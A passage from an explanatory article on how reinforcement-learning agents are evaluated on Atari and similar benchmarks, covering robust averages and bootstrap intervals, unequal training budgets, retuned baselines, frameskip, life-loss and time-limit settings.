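Since most teams can't do 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend three ways to get more information from three to ten runs, and they released free software that implements these methods.

The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, replaces the usual mean or median. Suppose an agent plays two games in four runs each, and its eight normalised scores are 0%, 5%, 20%, 40%, 50%, 150%, 300% and 2,500%. Dropping the lowest two and the highest two leaves 20%, 40%, 50% and 150%, which average 65%. The ordinary mean is 383%, nearly all of it from one run, and the median is 45%. The interquartile mean varies less than the median from one set of runs to another because the median depends on only the one or two scores in the middle. For SPR, the average difference between the interquartile mean from three runs and from 100 runs was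 0.6 percentage points, compared with 5 for the median.

A bootstrap interval shows how uncertain that average is. It treats the runs that researchers have as a stand-in for all the runs they might have had:

1. For each game, draw as many scores as there are runs, at random, returning each score to the pool after drawing it. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of all the drawn scores.
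3. Repeat this many times. Agarwal and colleagues used 50,000 repetitions.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*MHWA* uses this method. With all three runs pooled, MHWA has an interquartile mean of 88.4% (interval 73.6% to 103.1%), and JOWA-70M has 52.9% (interval 45.9% to 60.2%). The intervals do not overlap, so MHWA is very probably better over these 14 games, despite the confusion in Atlantis. Whether MHWA plays better than the human tester remains unclear, because 100% lies inside its interval.

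These intervals are probably too narrow. With three scores per game, the procedure can draw only ten different combinations for each game. Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals from three runs understate the uncertainty, while those from ten runs are about right. The intervals also don't account for how the agents would do on other games. When the team redrew the games as well as the runs, the intervals became much wider.

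A performance profile keeps information that a single average loses by showing, for every possible score, the fraction of all runs that scored higher. In the eight-score example, five of the eight runs beat 25%, so the curve is at 62.5% there. At 100%, the human score, it is at 37.5% because three runs scored higher. Raising the top score from 2,500% to 25,000% would add more than 2,800 percentage points to the mean but leave the curve unchanged below 2,500%.

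An agent whose curve is above another's everywhere is better by any reasonable average, but the curves often cross. IQN seems to have more runs than Rainbow above 200% of the human score, and fewer above most lower levels. Which agent is better depends on whether a user wants very high scores in some games or decent scores in more of them.

### Uncertainty and reliability

An agent can be unreliable even when the interval around its average is narrow. Tanaka and Mahmood point out that the interval shrinks as researchers add runs, while the spread of the runs stays the same. With 1,000 runs, researchers could know a method's average almost exactly even if the method fails a third of the time.

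The standard deviation, which measures spread, can also mislead. If 70% of runs score 800 and 30% score 0, which is similar to what Tanaka and Mahmood found on their pendulum task, the mean is 560 and the standard deviation is about 367. A paper would then report a range from 193 to 927, which excludes every failed run and is centred on a score that no run came near.

They recommend reporting the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a percentage of the range of possible scores for the task. In the imaginary example, where the maximum score is 1,000, this gives 80%. They also suggest plotting the learning curves of the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so that readers can see an actual bad run and a typical one. For comparison, the largest spread they found in ordinary image-recognition training was 5%.

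In a trial on five Atari games, DQN and Rainbow varied by similar amounts, and both varied a lot in some games. Rainbow scored higher on average but was no more dependable. Percentiles need many runs, though. With five runs, the 5th percentile is little more than the worst result, so percentiles suit large studies of one task better than the usual small studies of many games.

### The case for best scores

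Best scores are useful as demonstrations. If no agent has ever solved a game, one successful run may be the most important result in the paper. Li and colleagues report a similar case, in which a robot arm has to pick up an object and put it somewhere else. Three runs of their winning program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, while the original algorithm averaged 6.8. Reporting that the program learned the task in one of three runs would be more informative than giving the mean of 964.7, which is far from all three scores. That one success is encouraging, because the original algorithm had not learned the task at all.

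People who use these systems also have good reasons to keep only the best agent. A company that needs one working agent can train ten, test them all and keep the best, so the average score of the other nine doesn't matter to it. On this argument, the best of the ten scores is the right one to publish.

Agarwal and colleagues answer that "train ten agents and keep the best" is a different method from "train one agent". With the standard Atari allowance of 200 million frames per agent, it would use 2 billion frames per game. The best of ten runs is also only a single result for this larger method, so researchers would have to repeat the whole process several times to learn how well it usually works. A fair comparison would give the rival method ten tries as well. Their objection seems right. Under it, researchers can still report best scores if they label them as such, but they can't fairly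 compare one team's best with another team's average.

A best score also needs a second test, in which the same saved agent plays new episodes. This removes the luck of the first test but not the luck of the training run that produced the agent, so a claim about the method needs new training runs as well.

Sometimes researchers can show only one run, for example in a video. *WATERFALL* (2026) describes a system that trains agents with five or ten seeds, usually tests each one over 1,000 episodes, and shows the run whose average is closest to the median. An AI model judges the agents' behaviour from the recordings, and this rule is meant to keep it from judging them on an unusually lucky or unlucky run.

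## Do unequal training budgets decide which method looks better?

Even with many runs, a comparison between two agents can be unfair if one had more training. Training budgets on Atari range from 400,000 frames per game to tens of billions, and which method scores higher may depend on the budget. The comparison can also be unfair when both methods get the same number of frames, if researchers use more computing time for one or tune it more carefully.

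### Converting frames, steps and days

Two formulas cover most of the conversions:

game frames = agent steps × frameskip

hours of play = game frames / 216,000

The second formula uses the number of frames in an hour at 60 frames per second. The standard budget of 200 million frames (50 million steps) is 926 hours of play, or 38.6 days. Atari 100k is named for its 100,000 agent steps, which at the usual frameskip of 4 are 400,000 frames, or 1 hour and 51 minutes of play. The standard budget is therefore 500 times as large, not the 2,000 times you would get by dividing "200M" by "100k".

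Even specialists misstate training budgets. Castro gives the standard budget as about 38 hours of play, and Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, gives it as 38.6 hours, but both figures should be in days. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, equate 200 million frames with 500,000 agent steps instead of 50 million, in a footnote about the confusing terminology.

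These are slips in the text and don't affect the experiments. Confusing steps with frames when setting up an experiment would do more damage. A researcher who took the DQN paper's "50 million frames" for ordinary game frames, and not for agent steps, would stop DQN after 12.5 million steps, a quarter of its original training. The opposite mistake, reading "200 million frames" as steps, gives an agent 800 million frames, or about 154 days of play. If only one of the two methods in a comparison gets the wrong budget, the other has a fourfold advantage or handicap that has nothing to do with how well it learns. (The factor is the frameskip, so it would be five with the frameskip of 5 that Bellemare and colleagues first used.)

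### From 200 million frames to 78 billion

The best-known Atari agents had very different amounts of training. Ape-X and R2D2 are relatives of DQN that learn from many copies of a game running in parallel. MuZero learns to predict what will happen in the game and uses the predictions to plan. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* introduced MEME, a reworked version of Agent57.

| Agent | Year | Frames per game | Continuous play | Beat the human tester in all 57 games? |
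|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 200 million | 38.6 days | No |
| Rainbow | 2017 | 200 million | 38.6 days | No |
| Ape-X | 2018 | 22.8 billion | 12 years | No |
| R2D2 | 2018 | 37.5 billion | 20 years | No |
| MuZero | 2019 | 20 billion | 11 years | No |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 78 billion | 41 years | Yes |
| MEME | 2022 | 390 million | 75 days | Yes |

Some of these budgets are uncertain. Dorner gives 37.5 billion frames for R2D2, while Fan gives 10 billion, so an estimate of R2D2's gain per frame could be off by a factor of nearly four from the frame count alone. Dorner also found that the MuZero paper lists fewer frames for R2D2 than R2D2's developers did, and that the Agent57 paper's scores for R2D2 and MuZero differ from those in the original papers. For Agent57, the table counts only the frames it needed to pass the tester in every game, while Fan puts its training at 100 billion.

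More frames don't guarantee a better agent. MEME beat the tester in every game and Ape-X did not, even though MEME used less than a fiftieth as many frames. But we can't tell from the table how much of each agent's success came from its frames, because the agents also used different methods.

Dorner tried to separate the effect of more training frames from other improvements by comparing the best published median scores with and without a limit of 200 million frames. The best median doubled about every 12 months without the limit and about every 23 months with it. Dorner concludes that roughly half of the progress came from using more frames and the rest from better algorithms and more computation. This is a rough estimate because the trend lines rest on only a few results. Still, at a fixed 200 million frames, the median rose from DQN's 93.5% (over 49 games) to MuZero's 731%.

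The "200x faster" in the MEME paper's title also depends on how one measures the budget. It comes from dividing 78 billion frames by 390 million, the frames each agent needed for the game it took longest to master. When the MEME team compared the agents game by game, the savings ranged from 9-fold in Road Runner to 721-fold in Skiing, with a median of 35-fold. All of these are big improvements, but the typical saving is well below 200-fold.

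### SimPLe against Rainbow

The dispute over an agent called SimPLe shows how a budget can decide a comparison. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, wanted an agent that could learn a game in about two hours of play, as people can. SimPLe learns in rounds:

1. It plays the real game for 6,400 steps.
2. It trains a neural network on these recordings to predict the next screen and reward.
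3. It practises inside the predicted game, at least 800,000 steps at a time, and then returns to the real one.

After an initial batch of random play and 15 rounds, SimPLe had taken 102,400 steps in the real game and 15.2 million in a predicted version of it. Kaiser and colleagues compared it with Rainbow on 26 games. In more than half of them, Rainbow needed at least twice as many real steps to match SimPLe's score, and in Freeway it needed more than ten times as many.

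Considerable effort had gone into tuning Rainbow to learn from less data. But it was tuned to do well after a million steps, ten times the comparison's budget, because few researchers had tested agents on so little data before.

van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, had a theoretical reason to doubt the result. Rainbow stores its past experience and learns by replaying it. A perfect predictor that starts from situations the agent has already met would only reproduce that stored experience, and an imperfect one adds errors. So, they argued, practising on predictions of this kind should not beat replaying the real thing, provided that the agent replays it often enough.

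They made three changes to Rainbow. It learned after every step instead of every fourth, looked 20 steps ahead for rewards instead of 3, and started learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000. A delay of 20,000 steps is 0.04% of a 50-million-step run but a fifth of a 100,000-step one, which shows why the old settings suited a long run so much better. In 100,000 steps, Rainbow would update its network about 20,000 times with the original settings and about 98,000 times with the new ones.

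The retuned Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was about 25% ahead by 100,000. It scored higher than SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games. This version, called DER, is the baseline in the CURL and SUNRISE comparisons.

Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, reached a similar result by letting Rainbow update its network eight times per step, 32 times as often as in the original. The scores after 100,000 steps were:

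| Agent | Median over 26 games | Freeway score |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow with Kaiser and colleagues' settings | 2.3% | 0.1 |
| SimPLe | 10.2% | 16.7 |
| Rainbow with Kielak's settings | 20.4% | 25.0 |

Freeway had been the best example of SimPLe's advantage, and the retuned Rainbow beat it there by more than 8 points.

This doesn't show that Rainbow is better than SimPLe. Each agent scored higher in 13 games, and SimPLe has the higher mean of Kielak's normalised scores (about 37% to 29%), although Rainbow has the higher median. Kaiser and colleagues accepted in the final version of their paper that both retuned versions of Rainbow were on a par with SimPLe, winning 13 games each. (The count of 17 came from a comparison with SimPLe's first published results, which its developers later improved.) Castro has since described the retuned Rainbow as significantly stronger, which is a stronger claim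 than the final results support. Van Hasselt's team did only five runs per game, too few by Agarwal and colleagues' estimate to establish a 25% lead in medians. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the rise in Rainbow's own median from 2.3% to 20.4%.

Kielak found the same pattern with Episodic Backward Update (EBU), a variant of DQN that learns from whole episodes at a time. EBU's developers had reported better scores than DQN's in 20 of the 25 games Kielak used. When Kielak let DQN update at every step, EBU led in only 14. Kielak concludes that most recent gains in data efficiency came from extra updates rather than the new ideas. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two comparisons, but in both, the new method had trained more on each piece of data than the old one, and its advantage mostly disappeared when the old one was also trained more.

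### Changing the length of training

A longer test would also have changed SimPLe's result against PPO. After 100,000 steps, SimPLe was far ahead of PPO, and in some games it matched the score PPO reached after 10 million steps. SimPLe kept improving until about 500,000 steps, but by then PPO had caught up. Kaiser and colleagues reported this themselves and noted that methods which learn a model of the game often improve quickly at first but end with lower scores. Someone who read only the 100,000-step results might choose SimPLe for a project with ten times as much data, where it would have no advantage and would need more computing power.

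Obando-Ceron and colleagues studied the effect of training length on a much larger scale. They varied 12 kinds of hyperparameter, such as the size of the network and how often it updates, in two agents designed for Atari 100k, DER and a variant of DQN called DrQ(ε). They trained each version five times on 26 games, for about 108,000 runs in all, and compared the results after 100,000 steps with those after 40 million frames, a budget 100 times as large.

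To measure how much the order of the settings changed, they ranked the settings of each hyperparameter at both budgets. For each setting, they took the difference between its two ranks and divided it by the largest difference possible. The average of these figures is 0 if the order stays the same. If three settings come first, second and third at one budget and third, second and first at the other, the differences are 2, 0 and 2. Dividing by 2 and averaging gives 0.67. (The full method also allows for settings whose scores are too close to separate.)

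Most of the settings that worked best for the short budget were not the best for the long one. One of the most sensitive settings was Adam's epsilon, a tiny constant that mainly exists to prevent numerical errors during training and that researchers would normally leave alone. The best settings carried over fairly well from one agent to the other at the same budget, but poorly from one game to another. The rankings of batch sizes (how many stored experiences the agent learns from at once) were nearly opposite in Kangaroo and Gopher.

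Castro, a co-author of the study, cites it as evidence that the ranking of algorithms depends on the length of the experiment. The study mainly compares settings of the same agent, so SimPLe and PPO are the more direct example. But settings can affect the ranking of methods too. If researchers test two methods at a new budget with their old settings, the method whose settings happen to suit that budget has an advantage. Rainbow's settings suited 200 million frames, and it did badly on Atari 100k until researchers changed them.

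Researchers have used at least five training lengths on Atari: 100,000 steps and 4, 40, 100 and 200 million frames. Castro thinks the choice usually depends on computing costs and is somewhat arbitrary, and argues that it should depend on the research question. Training past the official limit is a useful precaution. The developers of BBF, an agent built for Atari 100k, trained it for longer to check that it could still improve and that they had not simply fitted it to a two-hour test.

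### How much tuning each method gets

Tuning is difficult to study when agents collect their own data, because changing the settings also changes what they experience. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) avoided this by studying offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset of recordings and never plays during training. They trained 162,864 agents with ten methods on 114 datasets, half from Atari games and half from tasks such as robot control and navigation. They tried about 200 combinations of settings for most pairs of method and dataset.

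Tuning reversed the order of two established methods, BCQ and IQL, which both try to avoid actions that the recordings give little information about. When Omi and colleagues ran the original programs with the developers' recommended settings, or the closest match available, BCQ came out ahead across 49 datasets. After tuning, IQL was ahead across the same datasets. The choice between recommended and tuned settings could therefore decide which method looks better in a paper.

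Behaviour cloning, a simple method that copies the recorded actions, also did better than in earlier comparisons, where it often finished near the bottom. In the Atari part of this study, a version that copies only the better recordings came first and ordinary behaviour cloning came second.

The amount of tuning needed depends on whether a researcher wants a good agent or a reliable ranking of methods. In the robot and navigation tasks, most of the improvement came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking took longer to settle. A team that stopped tuning when scores levelled off could still get the order wrong. On Atari, the ranking was fairly stable after 10 to 25 trials, while the scores kept rising.

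Omi and colleagues also found that scores varied more between settings than between random seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of method and dataset. This is partly because a wide search includes many poor settings. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were similar. But a researcher who takes a baseline's settings from an old paper can't assume that they are in the best quarter. If the settings are poor, running the baseline 100 times gives a more precise estimate of its score with those settings but doesn't show how it would perform with better ones.

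Tuning has the same problem as reporting only the best score, because the highest of 200 trials is partly due to luck. For their repeated tests, Omi and colleagues chose the settings that scored at the 95th percentile instead of the best ones, and retrained agents with them using five seeds.

### Frames are only one budget

A comparison can be equal in frames and unequal in almost everything else. At least four other budgets affect the result.

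Computation is how much calculation an agent does, including how often it learns from each piece of experience. Kielak's retuned Rainbow could see the same number of frames as the original but perform 32 times as many updates per step. SimPLe used even more computation because it also had to train its predictor. Kielak reports that SimPLe took more than three weeks to train on 100,000 steps, while the retuned Rainbow took less than a day on eight processor cores. The retuned Rainbow used frames as efficiently as SimPLe and needed far less computation.

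For model-based agents like SimPLe, the size of the budget also depends on which frames are counted. Fan argues that frames used to learn a model of the game or plan with it should count. If that includes the steps SimPLe simulated with its own model, its budget was about 15 million steps rather than 100,000. SimPLe's developers counted only real play because that is the part that would be slow and expensive outside a game. Both choices are reasonable, but the same agent can look very efficient or wasteful depending on which is used.

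Wall-clock time, the time that passes while an agent trains, depends heavily on hardware. DQN took 9.5 days to process 200 million frames, while MuZero processed 20 billion in 12 hours on dozens of specialised chips. MuZero had 100 times as much experience in about a twentieth of the time, so comparing the two by wall-clock time would make its training budget look smaller than DQN's when it was much larger.

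Published training budgets usually cover only the final agent and leave out tuning trials. Dorner gives the example of OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 agent whose developers changed its network repeatedly during the original training. Retraining the final design from scratch took less than a third as long. The shorter figure is right for someone who wants to repeat the result, but it leaves out most of the work of finding the design.

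An agent that starts from human demonstrations, which are recordings of people playing or carrying out a task, benefits from experience that doesn't appear in its own frame count. The same number of recordings may also help some methods more than others. In Omi and colleagues' study, ACT and VQ-BeT, which can imitate short sequences of actions, came first and second on recordings of humans. On recordings of trained agents, IQL had the highest interquartile mean. Only seven of the datasets came from humans, and none of those were from Atari games, so this is limited evidence about game-playing agents. It does suggest that a fair comparison needs to give each method the same recordings, not just the same number.

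### Equal budgets or unlimited ones?

Fan wants researchers to compete for the best Atari results within 200 million frames. On this view, a win that takes another 40 years of play is weak evidence of which method learns better, and very few real tasks could supply that much experience. A robot can't practise thousands of times faster than real time, and it may break. Kielak similarly argues that, for a fair comparison, developers who give a new method more updates should give the old one more too.

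The argument for large budgets is that they can show whether a result is possible at all. In 2020, nobody knew whether a single method could beat the human tester in all 57 games. Agent57 showed that one could, and it would have been odd to reject the result because it took too many frames. It also gave later researchers a working method to improve. MEME's developers started with Agent57, looked for what was slowing it down, and cut the number of frames needed by a factor of 200. Under a strict limit of 200 million frames, neither agent would have beaten the tester in every game.

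Small budgets can also make a benchmark easier. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* argues that Atari 100k encourages researchers to focus on games where rewards are easy to find, since two hours of play may not be enough to learn anything in the others. The choice of games supports this, because Kaiser and colleagues picked their 26 games from those in which SimPLe or Rainbow could beat random play within 100,000 steps. An agent can therefore do well on the benchmark without being able to explore, and a high score doesn't measure performance on games like Montezuma's Revenge.

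Both sides are right, but about different claims. To show that one method is better than another, researchers need to give both the same training budget and settings suited to it. Otherwise the experiment measures the difference in training as well as the difference in method. Any budget is fine for showing that a result is possible, as long as the researchers state it. A team goes wrong when it shows that something is possible with 20 billion frames and then puts its score in a table next to DQN's as evidence of a better learning method.

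Comparing methods at equal frames is also not always the right choice. Real experience is usually scarce for a robot, so it makes sense to fix the number of steps and leave computation unlimited. In a fast simulator, frames are nearly free and the main expense is computation. SimPLe and Rainbow would look about equally good when compared at equal steps but very different at equal computation.

### Plotting score against budget

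A graph of score against budget can answer both questions. Reading up from a fixed budget gives the score each method reaches with the same training. Reading across from a fixed score gives the amount of training each method needs to get there. Kielak's results for Breakout can serve as a small example:

| Agent | 100,000 steps | 500,000 steps | 1 million steps | 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
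| Rainbow, original settings | 1.2 | 4.5 | 15.6 | 32.4 |
| Rainbow, Kielak's settings | 9.8 | 29.8 | not tested | not tested |

With 100,000 steps, SimPLe scored 16.4, more than either version of Rainbow. Rainbow with its original settings needed more than a million steps to reach that score, which makes SimPLe look over ten times as efficient. With Kielak's settings, Rainbow reached it between 100,000 and 500,000 steps, so most of SimPLe's apparent advantage came from Rainbow's original settings. The original Rainbow was barely better than random play at 100,000 steps, but by 2 million it had slightly passed the human tester's 31.8 (first row).

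Dorner used published curves in this way to measure progress across the field. The number of frames the best method needed to match DQN's median score halved about every 11 months. For higher targets set by later agents, halving took up to 18 months. Measuring progress in frames avoids having to decide whether a score of 200% is twice as good as 100%, because needing half as many frames has a clear meaning.

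The main weakness of such curves is that researchers usually draw them from one long run with one group of settings. The early part then shows the progress of an agent set up for a long run, not how well it could have done if set up for a short one. Rainbow's early scores were poor for this reason. According to Dorner, retuning made it more than ten times as efficient on small budgets without any new algorithm. To show what a method can do at each budget, researchers would have to tune and train it separately for each one. That would take a lot of compute, but doing it for even two or three budgets would show whether the methods' ranking changes as training gets longer.

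## How far do frameskip and other game settings change a score?

Two agents given the same number of frames and equally careful tuning can still play different versions of the same game. Researchers choose how often the agent acts, which joystick moves it has, whether it receives a signal when it loses a life, and how long a game may last. Sometimes they just use their software library's defaults, which differ between libraries.

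### What the agent sees and when it acts

With a frameskip of 1, an agent makes a new choice on every frame. With a frameskip of 16, it picks an action and has to keep it up for more than a quarter of a second. The table shows what this means for an agent that looks at its last four images, as DQN does:

| Frameskip | Decisions per second | Decisions in 10 seconds | Weight of a reward 10 seconds away | Time covered by four images |
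|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 600 | 0.2% | 0.07 seconds |
| 4 | 15 | 150 | 22% | 0.23 seconds |
| 16 | 3.75 | about 38 | 69% | 0.83 seconds |

Most agents discount future rewards, giving each one less weight the more decisions away it is. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, a reward n decisions away is multiplied by 0.99ⁿ. At a frameskip of 1, a reward ten seconds away is 600 decisions away, so it is worth almost nothing to the agent. Researchers could raise the discount factor to compensate, but the agent would still have to work out which of the 600 decisions earned the reward.

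A longer skip also helps an agent to explore. An untrained agent that picks a random direction 60 times a second mostly jitters on the spot, while one that holds each direction for 16 frames travels farther. But control is coarser, because the agent can't stop or turn between decisions. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan et al., 2021) argues that the shorter chain of decisions can make up for this loss, so the agent may still learn to play better.

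Suppose that an agent with the usual frameskip of 4 chooses "left" after seeing frame 100:

1. The game runs frames 101 to 104 with the joystick held left. Any points scored on these frames count towards the reward for this decision.
2. The software discards the pictures from frames 101 and 102. It pools 103 and 104 into one image by taking the higher value of each pixel.
3. It converts the image to grey and resizes it to 84 by 84 pixels.
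4. It stacks this image with the previous three, which came from frames 99–100, 95–96 and 91–92. The agent looks at all four and chooses its next action, which starts on frame 105.

Pooling is necessary because some Atari games draw an object only on every other frame. On a 1970s television, the screen's glow lasted long enough to hide the gap, but an agent that saw single frames could miss the object. Stacking is used because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving.

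These steps are easy to get wrong. In *frame skipping and preprocessing for deep q networks on atari 2600 games*, the blogger danieltakeshi (2016) found the descriptions in the original DQN papers ambiguous. Castro's worked example at one point has a gap of five frames instead of four. The settings also interact. Raising the frameskip from 4 to 16 makes the agent's four images cover more than three times as much play, so an experiment that changes only the frameskip also changes how much recent play the agent sees.

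### Different games suit different frameskips

Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015), in *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, tested four frameskips on six Atari games. They did not use DQN. Their agents were small neural networks that improved by a form of simulated evolution, over 200 generations of 100 episodes each, and they averaged five runs for each setting. (They counted only the frames between decisions, so their skips of 0, 20, 60 and 180 are frameskips of 1, 21, 61 and 181 in the terms used here.)

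In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agents did best with the longest skip, which let them decide only once every three seconds. They scored 2,258 points, compared with 1,705 for the first version of DQN. An earlier evolved agent that acted on every frame had reached 2,508, so a long skip isn't necessary for a score this high. Agents did best in Space Invaders and Beam Rider when they decided about once a second. They did best in Pong and Breakout with no skipping, and the agents with the longest skip always scored zero in Breakout. This makes sense because the player has to put a small paddle under a moving ball, and three seconds is too long to hold one direction.

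The comparison with DQN favors the evolved agents, since the score for each run was the best single episode any agent had achieved so far. But Braylan and colleagues scored runs the same way at every frameskip, so this does little to weaken their main finding.

A frameskip that hardly affects scores in one game can ruin them in another. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) gives some support for this, using agents that learned by a method like DQN's but read the console's memory. In Seaquest, one agent scored 2,064 with a frameskip of 8 and 2,093 with 30, while a larger agent scored 2,284 with 8 and 2,044 with 30. In Breakout, scores were slightly worse at 8 than at 4, and the researchers didn't try 30 because earlier work had found it disastrous in that game.

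Castro varied DQN's frameskip and number of stacked images on five Atari games, with five seeds for each setting. Both had a large effect on the learning curves. Castro attributes this to the agent never seeing the full state of the game. If each observation contained everything that mattered, adding older images would make little difference.

One fixed frameskip is therefore a compromise across all the games. A team that picked the best frameskip for each game would probably get a higher average, but choosing the best of several results for each game would bias that average upward.

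### A fighter that decides once a second

In *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) used PPO to train agents to play Street Fighter II, a fighting game that seems to reward quick reactions. The agents played Ryu against another Ryu controlled by the game's own scripts. Some agents had a fixed frameskip, some had one that varied at random from one decision to the next, and some chose it along with each move.

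Each agent then played 100 games against the scripted Ryu and 20 games against each of 11 characters it had never fought. The last column averages those 11 results:

| Frameskip | Wins against Ryu | Average wins against unseen characters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4 | 74% | 14% |
| Fixed at 8 | 89% | 11% |
| Fixed at 16 | 100% | 7% |
| Fixed at 60 | 100% | 10% |
| Random, 4 to 16 | 80% | 33% |
| Chosen by the agent, 4 to 16 | 83% | 25% |
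| Chosen by the agent, 4 to 16 or 32 | 100% | 22% |

An agent that made one decision a second won every game against the opponent it had trained on. Nguyen and colleagues found that an agent that chose its own frameskip kept repeating the same few moves and preferred long skips regardless of its remaining health or its distance from the opponent. They concluded that the scripted fighters are vulnerable to a single repeated move, and that an agent finds such a trick more easily when each decision lasts longer.

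The results against other characters support this. The agent with a fixed frameskip of 4 had the lowest win rate of the fixed settings against Ryu, but the highest average against the other characters. Most individual results against those characters were close to zero, with a few large exceptions, such as the 60% that the agent with a frameskip of 16 won against Bison, the hardest opponent. An agent trained from scratch against any one of these characters could win every game, so each character seems to have its own weakness. A win rate of 100% here shows only that the agent found a way to beat one scripted opponent.

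Longer skips may also have given the agents more practice. Every agent trained for 10 million timesteps. If a timestep is one decision, as is usual with PPO, the agent with a frameskip of 4 played through 40 million frames and the one with 60 played through 600 million. Up to 15 times as much play could explain some of the rise in win rate from 74% to 100%. The published margins of error, such as 8.5 points either way for the 74%, account for chance in the 100 test games but not in training, so the smaller differences in the table might disappear if the agents were retrained.

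### When losing a life ends the episode

Many Atari games give the player several lives. Machado and colleagues describe two ways of handling them in training. An episode can end only when the game is over, or it can end each time the agent loses a life. DQN used the second method, in which the test score still comes from whole games.

Whether an episode ends at each lost life or only at "game over" affects how an agent learns to avoid dying, because training counts no reward after an episode ends. If a lost life ends the episode, the agent loses all later reward by dying, which gives it a strong incentive to stay alive. When the episode continues until "game over", the agent has to learn from its later scores how much dying reduces its reward.

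Ending episodes when the agent loses a life doesn't always help. Machado and colleagues cite earlier work in which it made an agent worse. A plausible reason is that some risks are worth losing a life for, and an agent trained this way will be too careful to take them. Machado and colleagues recommend using only the game-over signal, partly because the life counter is game-specific knowledge that a general agent shouldn't need. Toromanoff and colleagues also object that agents trained without the life signal are at an unfair disadvantage.

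Castro trained DQN both ways, again with five seeds, and found that the setting could change its performance a lot. He also checked the defaults in four popular software libraries. Dopamine and Gymnasium end an episode only when the game ends, while CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end it when a life is lost. Two teams could both run "DQN with default settings" and get different scores because of this difference alone.

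Some games, including Breakout, don't start until the player presses the fire button, and many games require another press after the player loses a life. An agent that hasn't learned this can be stuck on a frozen screen for a long time, filling its stored experience with useless images. CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 also press the button automatically when an episode starts. Combined with their other default, this restarts play after every death, so the agent doesn't have to learn how to do it.

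### Eighteen actions or fewer

The Atari joystick has nine positions, and the player can press fire or not in each, which makes 18 actions, but few games use them all. In Phoenix, a shooting game, several diagonal positions do the same thing as a plain left or right, so ALE can cut the list to eight. Most libraries use these reduced lists by default, and DQN and Rainbow used them too.

A shorter list of actions makes learning easier because the agent wastes fewer tries on moves that do nothing or duplicate another move. Castro found that this setting can also have a large effect on DQN. Toromanoff and colleagues follow Machado and colleagues in giving the agent all 18 actions in every game, so it has to learn which ones work. They also do this because the reduced list for some games has changed between versions of the standard Atari software, which caused trouble for people trying to reproduce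 a Breakout result.

Even the full list simplifies the original controls for some games. People first played Pong and Breakout with a paddle, a knob that turns smoothly, which ALE replaces with separate left and right moves. This may make the games harder or easier than they were for the original players, but it doesn't affect comparisons between agents that all use the same moves.

### How long a game may last

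Researchers usually stop an Atari game after a set time even if the agent is still alive. Machado and colleagues used a limit of 5 minutes, and many later papers use 30. Toromanoff and colleagues measured how much this matters by recording the scores of their own Rainbow agents after 5 minutes, after 30 minutes and with practically no limit:

| Game | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
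| Atlantis | 129,392 | 858,765 | never ends |
| Video Pinball | 96,345 | 656,572 | 2,197,678 |
| Enduro | 370 | 2,333 | 6,044 |
| Up 'n Down | 52,599 | 105,213 | 105,213 |
| Breakout | 173 | 173 | 173 |

In a game where the agent almost never dies, the score grows in proportion to the time limit, so a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute one. Breakout ends before 5 minutes are up, so the limit makes no difference. The same is true of 35 of the 61 games tested.

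That is why the median moves less than the scores in the table. On the scale where the human world record is 100%, Rainbow's median was 2.35% with a 5-minute limit, 2.61% with a 30-minute limit and 2.83% with no limit. The mean rose from 14.86% to 24.54%, and the number of games in which Rainbow beat the record went from zero to three. The agents were the same under every limit, so luck in training can't explain the differences.

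A change of this size can hide a new method's improvement. The team's improved agent, Rainbow-IQN, beat Rainbow at every time limit, but its median with 5 minutes was 2.61%, the same as Rainbow's with 30. If one paper had tested Rainbow-IQN for 5 minutes and another had tested Rainbow for 30, the two methods would have looked equally good.

Time limits also distort the comparison with people. The usual human scores for Atari games come from a tester who played for at most 5 minutes. In Atlantis, Rainbow scores about 1,570% of the human level in 5 minutes and about 12,230% in 30 minutes. The second score is nearly eight times the first because the agent could keep playing after the human had to stop.

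Time limits can also hide differences between good agents. Ape-X, Rainbow and IQN have almost identical published scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because all three were still playing when time ran out. The small gaps between their scores are weak evidence of which agent learned better.

Some published scores seem too high to have been reached within the 30-minute limit. The best Atlantis score Toromanoff and colleagues found in earlier papers was 2,311,815, for PPO. They consider it almost certainly wrong because no agent could score that much in 30 minutes, and their Rainbow agent would have needed about 80 minutes. The developers of C51, another relative of DQN, made the same mistake and later published a correction. Rainbow would have needed nearly two hours to reach the scores of more than 3 million in the three Atlantis runs discussed earlier, which suggests that those games also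 ran well past 30 minutes.

Toromanoff and colleagues would remove the time limit, since human records often take hours. Without one, though, some agents can play Atlantis and Defender for 100 hours without losing, so they have no final score, and the team had to count each of these games as 200% of the human record. In BattleZone, an emulator fault can freeze the game so that it never ends, and even 20 hours of random moves does not restart it. The team therefore stops a game after 5 minutes without any reward.

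With a short time limit, a score mostly measures how fast an agent earns points, while a long limit also makes it depend on how long the agent can survive. Both are worth knowing, and recording the score at several times during the same game takes very little extra work.

Researchers can also cut episodes short during training, which gives an agent more varied experience from the same number of frames. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* leaves EfficientZero, then the best agent on Atari 100k, out of its direct comparison partly because that agent's developers reset levels early.

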